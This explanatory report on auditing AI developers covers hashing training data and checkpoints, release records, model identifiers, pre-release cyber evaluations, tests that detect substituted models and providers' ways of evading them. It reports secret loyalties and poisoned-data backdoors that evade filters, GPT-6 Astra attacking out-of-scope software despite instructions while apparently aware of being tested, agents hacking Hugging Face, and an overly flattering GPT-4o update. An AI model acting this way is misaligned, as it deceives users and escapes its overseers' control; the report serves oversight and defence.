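Researchers are especially worried about secret loyalties, which make a model covertly serve a particular person, company or state. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, reports that developers can already train simple secret loyalties into models with published weights, and that these loyalties can evade tests based only on the model's answers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *conflict of interest* describes an experiment in which auditors had to find a hidden goal that researchers had planted in a model. Teams with access to the weights and training data found it, but a team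 that could only query the model did not.

Banerjee and Aarne think attackers would mainly use poisoned training data to plant a backdoor or secret loyalty. Roughly 250 poisoned documents have been enough for a simple backdoor, and filters may not catch them. In an attack called Phantom Transfer, poisoned examples got past a language model filter that had been given an exact description of the attack. The first hashes should therefore cover the training data and be computed before training starts.

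| First hash taken | A change it can reveal | A change it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| When the data arrives | An employee adds poisoned examples to the stored data | The supplier had already poisoned the data |
| When the run saves each checkpoint | Someone replaces a checkpoint before a restart | Poisoned examples added before the run |
| When training ends | Someone swaps the weights before release | A checkpoint replaced during training |
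| Just before publication | Someone alters the model on a download site | A swap in the company's own storage |

A company should take hashes at all four points, since each later hash covers files that didn't exist earlier.

Banerjee and Aarne note that there is no stable hash to check weights against during training, because the weights change at every step. But a saved checkpoint shouldn't change, so the training software can hash it in memory before writing it to disk. This is safer than hashing the stored file later. If the run saves a checkpoint at 2:00 and another program hashes it at 2:40, an intruder has 40 minutes to replace it, and the replacement will get a valid hash. The training software should also restart only from checkpoints whose hashes are on the signed list.

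The person who benefits from a secret loyalty could be an executive at the company. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, posted on the forum LessWrong, therefore recommends that developers apply strict access controls to executives too. For the same reason, the company should give an outsider the hashes of its data and checkpoints as training proceeds.

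## Identifying the model that is tested, approved and served

A matching hash shows that the weights in storage are the ones a company tested, but customers don't access those files directly. They specify a model identifier, the name or version string under which the company offers a model, and the company's servers select the files and settings used to respond. An auditor therefore has to trace the identifier to those exact files and settings and establish whether they are the ones that were tested and approved.

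### One name, many configurations

Suppose a company serves its final checkpoint at full precision and as two compressed copies, with four system prompts for different products and two settings for its safety filter. Customers can then get 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 combinations under one name, and the company may have tested only two of them.

Routing can also put several models behind one product name. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, the name covered a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them for each request. Smaller versions took over once a user reached a usage limit. Companies may also keep an older model as a fallback for when the main one is overloaded or a filter flags a request.

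Routing can go wrong by accident. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that an error had sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Those customers had requested the right model and could not have detected the error from its name.

Some parts also work only in combination, such as an adapter and its base checkpoint. Cesarano and Monperrus add the example of a prompt and the output format that other software expects. If a new system prompt makes the model answer in tables, a filter that reads only ordinary paragraphs might miss a dangerous answer, even though the filter and the weights haven't changed.

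### A release record

A company can deal with this by keeping a release record that lists every part of a release and its hash. These example entries are invented.

| Part of the release | What the record fixes | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The name customers use | model-5-2026-11-03 |
| Final checkpoint | Hash of the manifest of weight files | 7c1e… |
| Compressed copies | Hash of each copy and of the program that made it | 8-bit copy, 51ab… |
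| Tokenizer and settings | Hashes of the files, and limits such as the longest answer | e09d…; 32,000 tokens |
| System prompts | Hash of each prompt, and the product that uses it | Phone app, 2f70… |
| Safety filters | Hash of each filter's weights, and the score at which it blocks | b8c4…; blocks above 0.8 |
| Routing and fallback | Hash of the rules, and the release hash of every other model they can choose | When overloaded, use Model 4, release 93d2… |

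The company hashes the finished list to get a release hash, which identifies the whole assembly. The evaluation report cites the release hash and states which combination of parts each test used. The approvers then sign an approval that cites the release hash and the hash of the report. The servers load only parts that belong to an approved release and log the release hash with every answer.

The report and the approval have to be separate documents because a file can't contain its own hash. If the list included the approval and the approval cited the list's hash, each would have to be finished before the other.

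If an engineer later raises the filter's blocking score from 0.8 to 0.9, the release hash changes and the old approval no longer applies. Test results for the weights alone are still valid because the weights' hash hasn't changed, but results from tests that included the filter are no longer valid. Deciding which tests to repeat still takes judgement, particularly after a small change to a prompt.

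The evaluation report needs a hash because companies revise these documents too. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised it on three later dates that month. One revision corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests that OpenAI had misconfigured. Others added appendices on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. OpenAI published the corrections with a change log, which is good practice, but anyone who approved Astra based on the card in early September relied on different health scores from the ones it contains now.

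OpenAI also warns that the card's scores for earlier models may come from later versions than it originally tested. A reader who sees that Astra outscored GPT-5.6 Sol can't be sure which version of Sol was used in the comparison. A release hash beside each score would identify the version.

### Dated identifiers and aliases

Developers of AI models commonly offer two kinds of name. A dated identifier is supposed to refer to one fixed version, while an alias refers to whichever version the company currently prefers. In 2023, OpenAI's customers could request "gpt-4-0314" or "gpt-4-0613", versions from March and June, or simply "gpt-4". In late June the company moved the alias from the March version to the June one, so a program that requested "gpt-4" got a different model without any change to its code.

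Anthropic's 2025 developer documentation described the same arrangement. Snapshots with the same date were identical on every platform and didn't change, while an alias moved to the newest snapshot, typically within a week of its release. Anthropic recommended the dated names for finished products. An alias is fine for experimenting, but evaluation reports and hospitals that have checked a model's answers should use the dated name.

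Customers still have to trust that a dated name always refers to the same model, because they can't see the files behind it. The name may also cover less than they assume, since the company might keep the weights fixed but change a filter or the precision at which it serves them. The company could include the first few characters of the release hash in the identifier, which would at least commit it to one exact assembly that an auditor could later check.

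People who use a chatbot in an app usually see no version date. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT without changing the name users saw. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering, and the name again stayed the same.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying primes fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June versions. Cesarano and Monperrus cite this finding and say that users could not select the earlier version, but that seems to be wrong, because OpenAI offered both versions under dated names for a while.

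The study's figures also need careful interpretation, because its first edition tested only prime numbers. It reported a fall from 97.6% to 2.4%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested composite numbers as well, and argued that the fall reflected a change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability, because GPT-4 had mostly switched from answering "prime" to answering "not prime". A model that always answers "not prime" scores 0% if all the numbers are prime and 50% if half of them are, regardless of its ability at arithmetic.

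Chen and colleagues then added composite numbers, which gave the figures of 84% and 51%. A model that always gave the same answer would score almost exactly 51%, but 84% is much better than that, so the objection doesn't explain the whole fall. Chen and colleagues attributed part of the fall to the June version being less willing to reason step by step when asked, which is again a change in behaviour. The distinction hardly mattered to a customer whose product depended on the answers, because the product would have stopped working either way.

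### Llama 4 on a public leaderboard

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. Its announcement cited a score that put Maverick second on the leaderboard of LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. But the score came from an "experimental chat version", not the version Meta had released.

Meta had labeled the tested model "experimental", but many readers thought the score belonged to the model they could download. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters, and LMArena changed its rules. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena later tested it.

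If LMArena had published a hash of the weights it tested, anyone who downloaded Maverick could have easily checked whether their copy had the same weights. But LMArena would have had to get that hash from Meta, because it tests many models through their developers' services and never holds the files.

### Government tests of unreleased versions

Government evaluators often test a model before its release, so some difference between the tested and released versions is normal, but readers should be able to find out about it.

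The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model completed "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in three of ten attempts, but failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives the model's announcement date, the number of attempts and the limit on how much text the model could use, but doesn't identify the checkpoint or state whether any safeguards were on.

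A month later, AISI tested what it called a newer Mythos Preview checkpoint. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes the results, which were six successes in ten attempts at The Last Ones and three in ten at Cooling Tower. The gap between the two checkpoints at The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement, because equally good checkpoints would show a gap at least that large in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five. The three successes at Cooling Tower are better evidence, since no model had completed that simulation before. The statement that Mythos Preview can't complete Cooling Tower was correct in April and false in May, although the model's name hadn't changed.

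AISI disclosed more about its test of GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the institute tested the model in a simulation before its public release, with the classifiers that block cyberattacks switched off. Astra completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI said the main limitation was that the model was aware of being in a simulation, and noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour.

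The same thing happened with the next version. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that in December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in all 12 attempts. AISI said the models it tested lacked the public versions' guardrails. According to the Turkish news site TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI added that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had tighter safeguards. By then the model had been on sale for two weeks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes a British official warning against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization.

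Evaluators have a good reason to switch safeguards off, because somebody who stole the weights could run the model without its filters, and a customer might find a way past them. OpenAI says that AISI switched off the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol in an earlier test to measure the model's underlying capability. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the EU's code of practice for AI developers, gives outside evaluators access to versions with minimal safety mitigations for the same reason.

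But such a test provides little evidence of what an ordinary customer could do. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* notes that neither of the two models involved in an incident during AISI's July tests was on sale in the configuration tested. To support a claim about the product, an evaluator would need to run a second test with the filters and system prompt that customers get.

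If the tested model differs from the one served, the results can be wrong in either direction. Testing without safeguards will usually overstate what customers can do with the model. Testing an early checkpoint may understate it, as the first Mythos result did. A developer could publish a reassuring result from an early checkpoint with strict filters, then sell a later checkpoint with looser filters.

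Sometimes an evaluator has to rely on an older version of a model. AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 in July but got no access to Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Readers may mistakenly apply the earlier results to the newer model because the names are so similar.

An evaluator can prevent most of this confusion by stating in a sentence or two which model it tested. AISI did so in November 2025, when it described one of the models in a set of alignment tests as a "pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5". Publishing the release hash would be even better. An evaluator that can only use the model through the developer's service can't compute the hash, but it can ask the developer for it in writing at the time of the test. An auditor with access to the developer's servers could later check that the hash was correct.

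### What outsiders can test

Customers can't hash a model they reach over the internet, but they can compare its answers with those of a trusted copy. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) develops a statistical test for this comparison. A language model gives varied answers to the same prompt, so the test checks whether two sets of answers plausibly come from the same source.

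The test needs a measure of how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which both have the same token. They then calculate

*D* = (average similarity within the reference's answers) + (average similarity within the service's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

If both sets come from the same model, answers should be about as similar between the sets as within them, and *D* should be close to zero. Suppose the reference answers a prompt with "the red car" and "the red bus", while the service answers "a blue car" and "a blue van". The two answers in each set have two matching words. Only one of the four comparisons between the sets has a match ("car"), so the average is 0.25 and *D* = 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.25 = 3.5.

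To check whether 3.5 is unusually large, the tester can shuffle the four answers into new pairs and recalculate. There are only three ways to pair them, and the other two give −1 and −2.5. The real pairing gives the largest value, but that would happen by luck one time in three, so four answers are too few to rule out luck. With hundreds of answers, there are so many possible groupings that the real one is unlikely to give the largest value by luck.

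Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. They used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, with an average of ten answers per prompt, and set the false alarm rate at 5%. Across several models and alterations, including quantizing the weights and adding a hidden watermark to the text, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning that it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the fine-tuning data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

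In the summer of 2024, they applied the test to 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. Because a provider might reasonably use either 32-bit or 16-bit weights, they flagged a service only if its answers differed from those of both versions. They also lowered the false alarm rate to 1%, so they expected fewer than one false alarm if all 31 services were honest.

The test flagged 11 services: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Some were further from Meta's weights than a different model would have been. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The findings are more than two years old, so they don't describe these companies' services today.

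A failure doesn't show that a company cheated. The provider might have quantized the weights, added a watermark or made a mistake in the settings that control how varied the answers are. Perplexity's answers to one prompt, for instance, were noticeably more alike than the reference model's. At the time, only two of the nine companies disclosed any change that could alter the answers. (One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.)

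### Evading the test

A provider that wants to deceive customers can make detection much harder. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines several ways to do this.

The simplest way to evade identification is to substitute a very similar model. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of four models from those of their quantized copies, and every classifier performed at about chance. The same approach had earlier been about 98% accurate at telling unrelated models apart. Asking the model what it is doesn't help either. Models rarely give their own size or precision correctly, and a system prompt saying "you are Llama" was often enough to make other models identify themselves as Llama.

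A provider can also send only some requests to the cheaper model. If it substitutes a share *s* of the answers, the expected value of *D* falls to *s*² times its full value. Substituting a fifth of the answers leaves 4% of the signal, but the provider still makes a fifth of the saving. Cai and colleagues confirmed that the test loses power as the share falls. For smaller models, it rarely detected quantization even when every answer came from the quantized copy, a much worse result than Gao and colleagues had reported. It isn't clear why the results differ so much, since the two teams used similar prompts, although Gao and colleagues' median also included alterations such as watermarks.

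A more devious provider could recognize the auditor's questions. If it keeps a list of well-known benchmark prompts, it can send those to the real model and everything else to the substitute. An auditor should therefore use prompts that look like ordinary customer requests, and preferably send them from ordinary customer accounts.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test designed to audit such providers. As *DiFR* (2025) summarizes the method, the auditor asks the service each question only once and gets about 100 answers from a local copy of the model. The auditor then ranks the service's answer among the local ones by the probability the local model assigns to each. If the models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so answers that keep landing near the bottom show that something has changed.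 Asking each question once avoids repetition that might reveal the audit.

These methods compare overall patterns of answers. An auditor with a copy of the weights can run a stricter check if the provider agrees to use a known random seed. The auditor can then predict almost every token, apart from small differences caused by rounding. *DiFR* takes this approach.

Models that act as agents can also be tested by the tools they choose. *AgentProv* (2026) gives the service tasks with several available tools and records which one it picks. Suppose the reference model chooses a web search in 70 of 100 trials and a calculator in 30, while the service chooses them in 45 and 55. The squared distance between the two patterns is (0.70 − 0.45)² + (0.30 − 0.55)² = 0.125. With enough trials, the test can detect any difference in these choices, but it would miss a change that affects only what the model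 writes.

Resellers appear to be a bigger problem than the large cloud companies. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined 24 "shadow" services, which offer access to well-known models through unofficial channels. Eleven failed a test that identifies models by their answers to chosen questions, and another three deviated substantially from the official versions. Two services sold as GPT-5 behaved more like the Chinese models GLM-4 or DeepSeek-V3. Others charged for a DeepSeek model that reasons before answering but seemed to deliver one that doesn't. The test can be wrong about an individual service, since a hidden system prompt also changes the answers, but this is unlikely to explain all 11 failures.

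Most of these tests need a trusted copy for comparison, which outsiders don't have for closed models such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders can still compare this month's answers with last month's, or one cloud company's service with another's. Neither comparison shows whether the model being served is the one the developer tested. An auditor with inside access can check this much better by running the approved weights on a separate machine and comparing the answers with those from the public service.

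### Attested serving

Cai and colleagues conclude that tests based on text alone are too easy to evade, and suggest that providers use attested hardware, which could also record a training run. The server's protected software would hash the weights as it loads them, and the chip would sign that hash together with the hash of the serving program and a fresh encryption key. The customer's software would check the hashes against the release record and encrypt its request with that key. A different machine couldn't read the request, so the provider couldn't pass the check on one server and answer from another.

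Apple has used part of this design since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes the measurements of its server software in a log that accepts additions but no changes, and a phone sends data only to servers that attest that they are running software in the log. Apple built this system to protect users' privacy, but the same mechanism can identify a model if the measurements include its weights.

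Attestation is easier for serving than for training, because serving one copy of a model takes far fewer machines than a training run and the weights don't change. It would be the most direct solution to model substitution if frontier developers adopted it. As with training, the customer would still have to trust the chip's maker and whoever guards the machines. The customer's software must also refuse any server without a valid attestation. Otherwise, the provider could attest to a few servers and send most requests elsewhere.

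A valid attestation also gives the customer a hash, which is useful only when an evaluation report cites the same one. Aguirre and Millet warn that without this link, an auditor could correctly certify one model while the company puts another into production, and users would have no way to tell.

### Cars and voting machines

Other industries have had to link approvals to software that keeps changing. UN Regulation 156, adopted in 2020, covers software updates in vehicles. A manufacturer can give the approved software a code called an RXSWIN, where the X stands for the relevant regulation's number, such as 79 for steering. One code may cover software in several of a car's control units. An inspector can read the code through the car's diagnostic port, and the manufacturer must protect it against unauthorized changes.

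The manufacturer must change the code when an update to the relevant software requires an extension of the car's approval or a new approval. A fix to the radio would not change the steering code, and a minor fix to the steering software might not either. The code therefore doesn't identify the exact files. To identify them, the manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions belonging to each code, with data such as hashes for checking them. AI developers could also keep both, using a public identifier that changes when the approval has to change and a release record that changes with every update.

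US voting machines get a stricter check. Under the federal Election Assistance Commission's certification programme, an accredited laboratory carries out a "trusted build". It sets up a clean computer, checks the hashes of the source code it has reviewed, and compiles the code itself with the manufacturer's representatives present. It then hashes the result and deposits a copy in a repository. The manufacturer must supply tools for comparing installed software with the certified version, so that counties can check their machines before an election. Federal certification is voluntary, but many states require it in some form.

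A laboratory can't rebuild a frontier model this way, but an outside witness could watch the company hash the final checkpoint, make the compressed copies and load them onto the servers. The witness could then keep a signed list of the hashes.

Cars and voting machines are outside the manufacturer's control, so an inspector can plug in a cable and examine them directly. A served model stays on the developer's computers, where the developer could change it an hour after the inspector leaves. Paperwork cannot make up for this difference, so auditors would need regular unannounced checks or attested serving.

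### When the law treats a changed model as new

European and American laws handle changes to a model differently, and none of them relies on its name.

METR quotes the European Commission's guidelines, under which a model's lifecycle begins at the start of its large pretraining run and includes any later development by the same provider. A company could fine-tune a model for a year and release five versions under five names, and they would all count as one model.

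Another company that modifies the model can become responsible for it. The guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵, which fine-tuning rarely comes close to.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, the original developer must update its report on a model when a change materially undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. More training could do this, as could new tools or more computing power for each answer. If the developer makes such a change on purpose, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model.

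The Code also requires a full reassessment of the most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions. According to METR, these apply when the model has not changed, when a more capable replacement is due within a month, or when the model counts as similarly safe or safer than one already assessed. METR's example framework adds lighter checks at other times, including after each phase of post-training and before the model gets new tools. Those checkpoints suit a release record well because an entry in the record would change at each one.

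California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough. The same change could therefore require a report from one company but not another.

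SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a company pretrains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses another 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the model crosses the threshold during post-training.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Its final version largely follows California's law and also makes the duty to report depend on whether a modification is substantial. The version the state legislature first passed in 2025 would also have covered some models distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing.

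Under its own criteria, a developer might not count a quantized copy, a looser filter or a new fallback model as a substantial modification, but ten such changes in a row could still produce a very different product. An auditor should therefore compare the current release record with both the previous one and the one the last published report was based on, since a company that only compares each version with the one before it may never find a change large enough to report.

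## Carrying out the audit and judging its result

Comparing release records is one of many checks in an audit, and financial auditors already have a routine for organizing them. A mistake in accounting software can make a company's accounts wrong, so auditors of US public companies examine how the company approves, tests and installs changes to that software. They call these safeguards program-change controls. An auditor of an AI developer can work in much the same order: agree on criteria, scope and access, follow one release from start to finish, test the controls, interview staff, and report findings that expire when the facts change.

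### Criteria and scope

Criteria are the statements the auditor will check. Most will come from the developer's own policies and, like OpenAI's guideline about graders, will need restating as claims the auditor can test against evidence. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has deployed externally and "in some cases" models it uses internally. To make that testable, OpenAI would have to list the internal models the framework covered during the audit period. "We review changes to system prompts" could become "between 1 July and 31 December, no prompt went live until someone other than its writer had approved that exact version". The dates matter because a control that works on the day of the auditor's visit may not have worked earlier in the period.

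Scope is harder to settle, because an audit's findings can all be correct and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, and give the example of a developer whose main public model is well controlled while an internal model with broader permissions gets much less attention. Another developer might protect its public service well but leave its training infrastructure exposed.

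The auditor should begin with a list of every model in use, including internal tools and versions made for particular customers, and choose which ones to audit. If the company insists on leaving some models out, the report should name them or at least give the number left out.

### Access

The auditor needs to search the version history, job logs and release records directly. If the company supplies exported files instead, the auditor can't tell what the export left out. Read-only access to the original systems solves this without letting the auditor alter anything.

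Developers will worry about leaks, since these records contain some of their most valuable secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest having auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored, company-issued devices. They also borrow an idea from company mergers called the "clean team", a small group that sees confidential information but stays out of any decision where that information could create a conflict of interest. Not every auditor needs to see everything. One could check that a training job loaded the approved data while another, who never sees the data, reviews the approvals.

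Software can also do some of the work. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested PySyft, which lets each side keep its own material hidden during an evaluation. So far they have used it only on small systems that weren't in production.

The company shouldn't be able to watch the auditor work. If its managers can see that the auditor has searched for one training run three times, they know which records to alter or delete.

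### Following one release

Financial auditors use a walkthrough to learn how a process works in practice. They follow a single transaction from beginning to end, using the same documents and software as the staff. At a model developer, the natural choice is to follow a release, and it makes sense to trace it backwards.

The auditor might start with an answer that a customer received on 12 November. The auditor uses the release hash in the server's log to find the release record, the approval and the evaluation report, then follows the build records back from the final checkpoint through fine-tuning and pretraining to the data manifest and the code. At each stage, the person who does the job demonstrates it and explains what happens when something goes wrong.

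Suppose the manager signed the approval at 16:10, but the first server loaded the release at 14:30. The engineer explains that the manager had already agreed by phone. That may well be true, but the servers should have refused the release until 16:10. The auditor has learned that they don't check for an approval.

An auditor who started with the approval forms and worked forwards would never come across a release that had no form.

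### Testing design and operation

A control is well designed if it would prevent or reveal the problem it is meant to address when people follow it. It operated effectively if people did follow it throughout the period. These need separate tests. A rule that the team leader must approve every change to a grader is badly designed if team leaders can approve their own changes, even if they signed off every change that year. A rule requiring two approvers is better, but it may have failed to operate in August if one of them went on holiday and lent the other a password.

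The auditor can test a control's design by trying to get around it. Financial auditors often test an automated control only once for each kind of case, since a program treats the same input the same way every time. They can carry the result over to the next year if program-change controls are sound and nobody has changed the relevant software. An AI auditor could likewise test once whether the server refuses an unapproved prompt, then check the version history for changes to the code responsible.

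People are less consistent, so the auditor has to look at many examples of anything they do by hand.

### How many changes to test

Say a developer made 800 changes to its prompts, filters and graders in six months. The auditor picks 25 at random, a common sample size in financial audits for a control that operates very often, and finds that somebody approved all 25 in advance. If 5% of the changes had really gone live without approval, the chance of picking none of them would be about

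(1 − 0.05)²⁵ = 0.28

If the failure rate is 5%, a random sample of 25 changes would contain no failures more than a quarter of the time. With 59 changes, the chance falls to 4.8%.

| Changes tested, all approved | Chance of missing a 1% failure rate | Chance of missing a 5% failure rate | Chance of missing a 10% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 78% | 28% | 7% |
| 59 | 55% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| 299 | 4.95% | Almost zero | Almost zero |

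A sample of 25 items is easier to justify when the auditor has other evidence that the control works. An auditor who relies on the sample alone should test at least 59.

If the auditor finds one unapproved change among 25, the observed failure rate is 4%, but a true rate as high as about 18% is still plausible. To rule out a 5% rate with the same confidence as 59 clean results would give, the auditor would need no more than one failure in a sample of 93. The auditor should choose the sample size and the permitted number of failures beforehand, because otherwise they can keep sampling more changes until the result looks acceptable.

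This assumes that the list of changes is complete. Suppose 40 of the 800 changes bypassed the approval system, and the company produces its list from that system. The auditor could test all 760 changes on the list and find that every one was approved, even though the true failure rate is 5%. The list should instead come from the servers, by comparing the live prompts, filters and graders from one day to the next. The auditor can then look for the approval behind each difference.

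The calculation also assumes that failures turn up in the sample by chance. A random draw from the full list meets this assumption even if failures cluster, but auditors sometimes take a convenient batch, such as all the changes from one week in July. A batch like that meets the assumption only if failures are spread evenly over the year, which is unlikely because people skip approvals when they are in a hurry.

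Some failures also matter much more than others. If the only unapproved changes were four emergency fixes the night before a launch, a random sample of 59 would have about a 26% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor should therefore check every emergency change and every change to the most sensitive code, then sample the rest. As with sampled training steps, the auditor should reveal which changes it has chosen only when the company can no longer alter the records.

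### Interviews as evidence

US auditing standards don't allow an auditor to conclude that a control works just because staff say it does. Interviews are most useful for finding where to look. For example, an engineer might mention that her team usually restarts crashed runs from a shared folder, and the auditor may then discover that the folder isn't listed in any build record.

This works best if the auditor chooses whom to interview and can talk to them privately. OpenAI's pilot with Apollo Research, one of the outside groups it has let in to assess its models, is more restrictive. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the outside groups can read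 the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

thezvi reports that Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule has some merit, since an offhand remark can be wrong. But an employee who knows that colleagues backdated approvals is unlikely to mention it if the company will be asked to confirm the story.

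A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 made this problem more serious. The company had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and had examined the incident from outside.

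Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

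OpenAI gave a different account in a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. It said an investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It added that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm, and that it had not fired anyone for raising safety concerns. The company also said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, which urged it to keep working with outside evaluators.

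The public statements don't show who is right. Either way, the dismissals could make other employees less candid. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. This is a second-hand account from one side of the dispute, but an auditor should take the possibility of such fear seriously, because frightened staff will give the same reassuring answers as staff who have nothing to report.

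Before the interviews start, the company could tell every employee in writing which subjects they may discuss with the auditor. It could also promise in writing to inform the auditor if it disciplines anyone who took part.

### Findings, report and expiry

A useful finding includes the criterion, the facts, the likely cause and the possible effect. Financial auditors grade weaknesses by how large an error could get through and how likely that is. An AI auditor should do the same instead of counting missing signatures. If one employee can both replace the stored weights and sign the replacement, that is a more serious weakness than twelve late approvals for spelling corrections, even if the employee has never done it.

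The company should get a chance to correct factual errors before publication. If it claims to have fixed a problem, the auditor needs to test the fix, which didn't happen with GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a way round all the model's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI claimed to have fixed this and cited its own external tests, but the institute couldn't verify the final configuration.

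Developers will also want to remove secrets from the public report. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI can request redactions of any non-public information, and Transluce, a non-profit, can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo's terms don't let OpenAI request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Nearly all the evidence in a process audit comes from non-public records, so redaction would affect it more than most model tests, and the public might learn that a control failed but not how it failed.

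Every conclusion should have an expiry condition. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions stop being true. Release hashes make part of this easy. If the report covers three releases and the company puts a fourth into service, the report doesn't apply to the fourth. A conclusion about the approval process can last longer, until the software or the people involved change.

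### The four AI Assurance Levels

The sampling and interviews described here would support only moderate confidence in the audit's conclusions. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how sure an auditor is of the conclusions. A high level doesn't mean the company is safe, since an auditor could be very sure that its safeguards are poor.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Evidence from training | What could escape the auditor |
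|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | The company's statements about its training process | Undisclosed training runs and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Samples of training logs, parts of the training data, records of how the company allocated its computing | Problems outside the samples, hidden runs and sophisticated fraud |
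| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All the training data, detailed logs, and computing records backed by cryptographic evidence such as proof of training | Deception that corrupts the monitoring system or involves several parties, and altered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs on all infrastructure, attested hardware, and inspection of data and weights | Completely new methods of evasion, and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

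(The costs are loose estimates, which Brundage and colleagues call very uncertain.)

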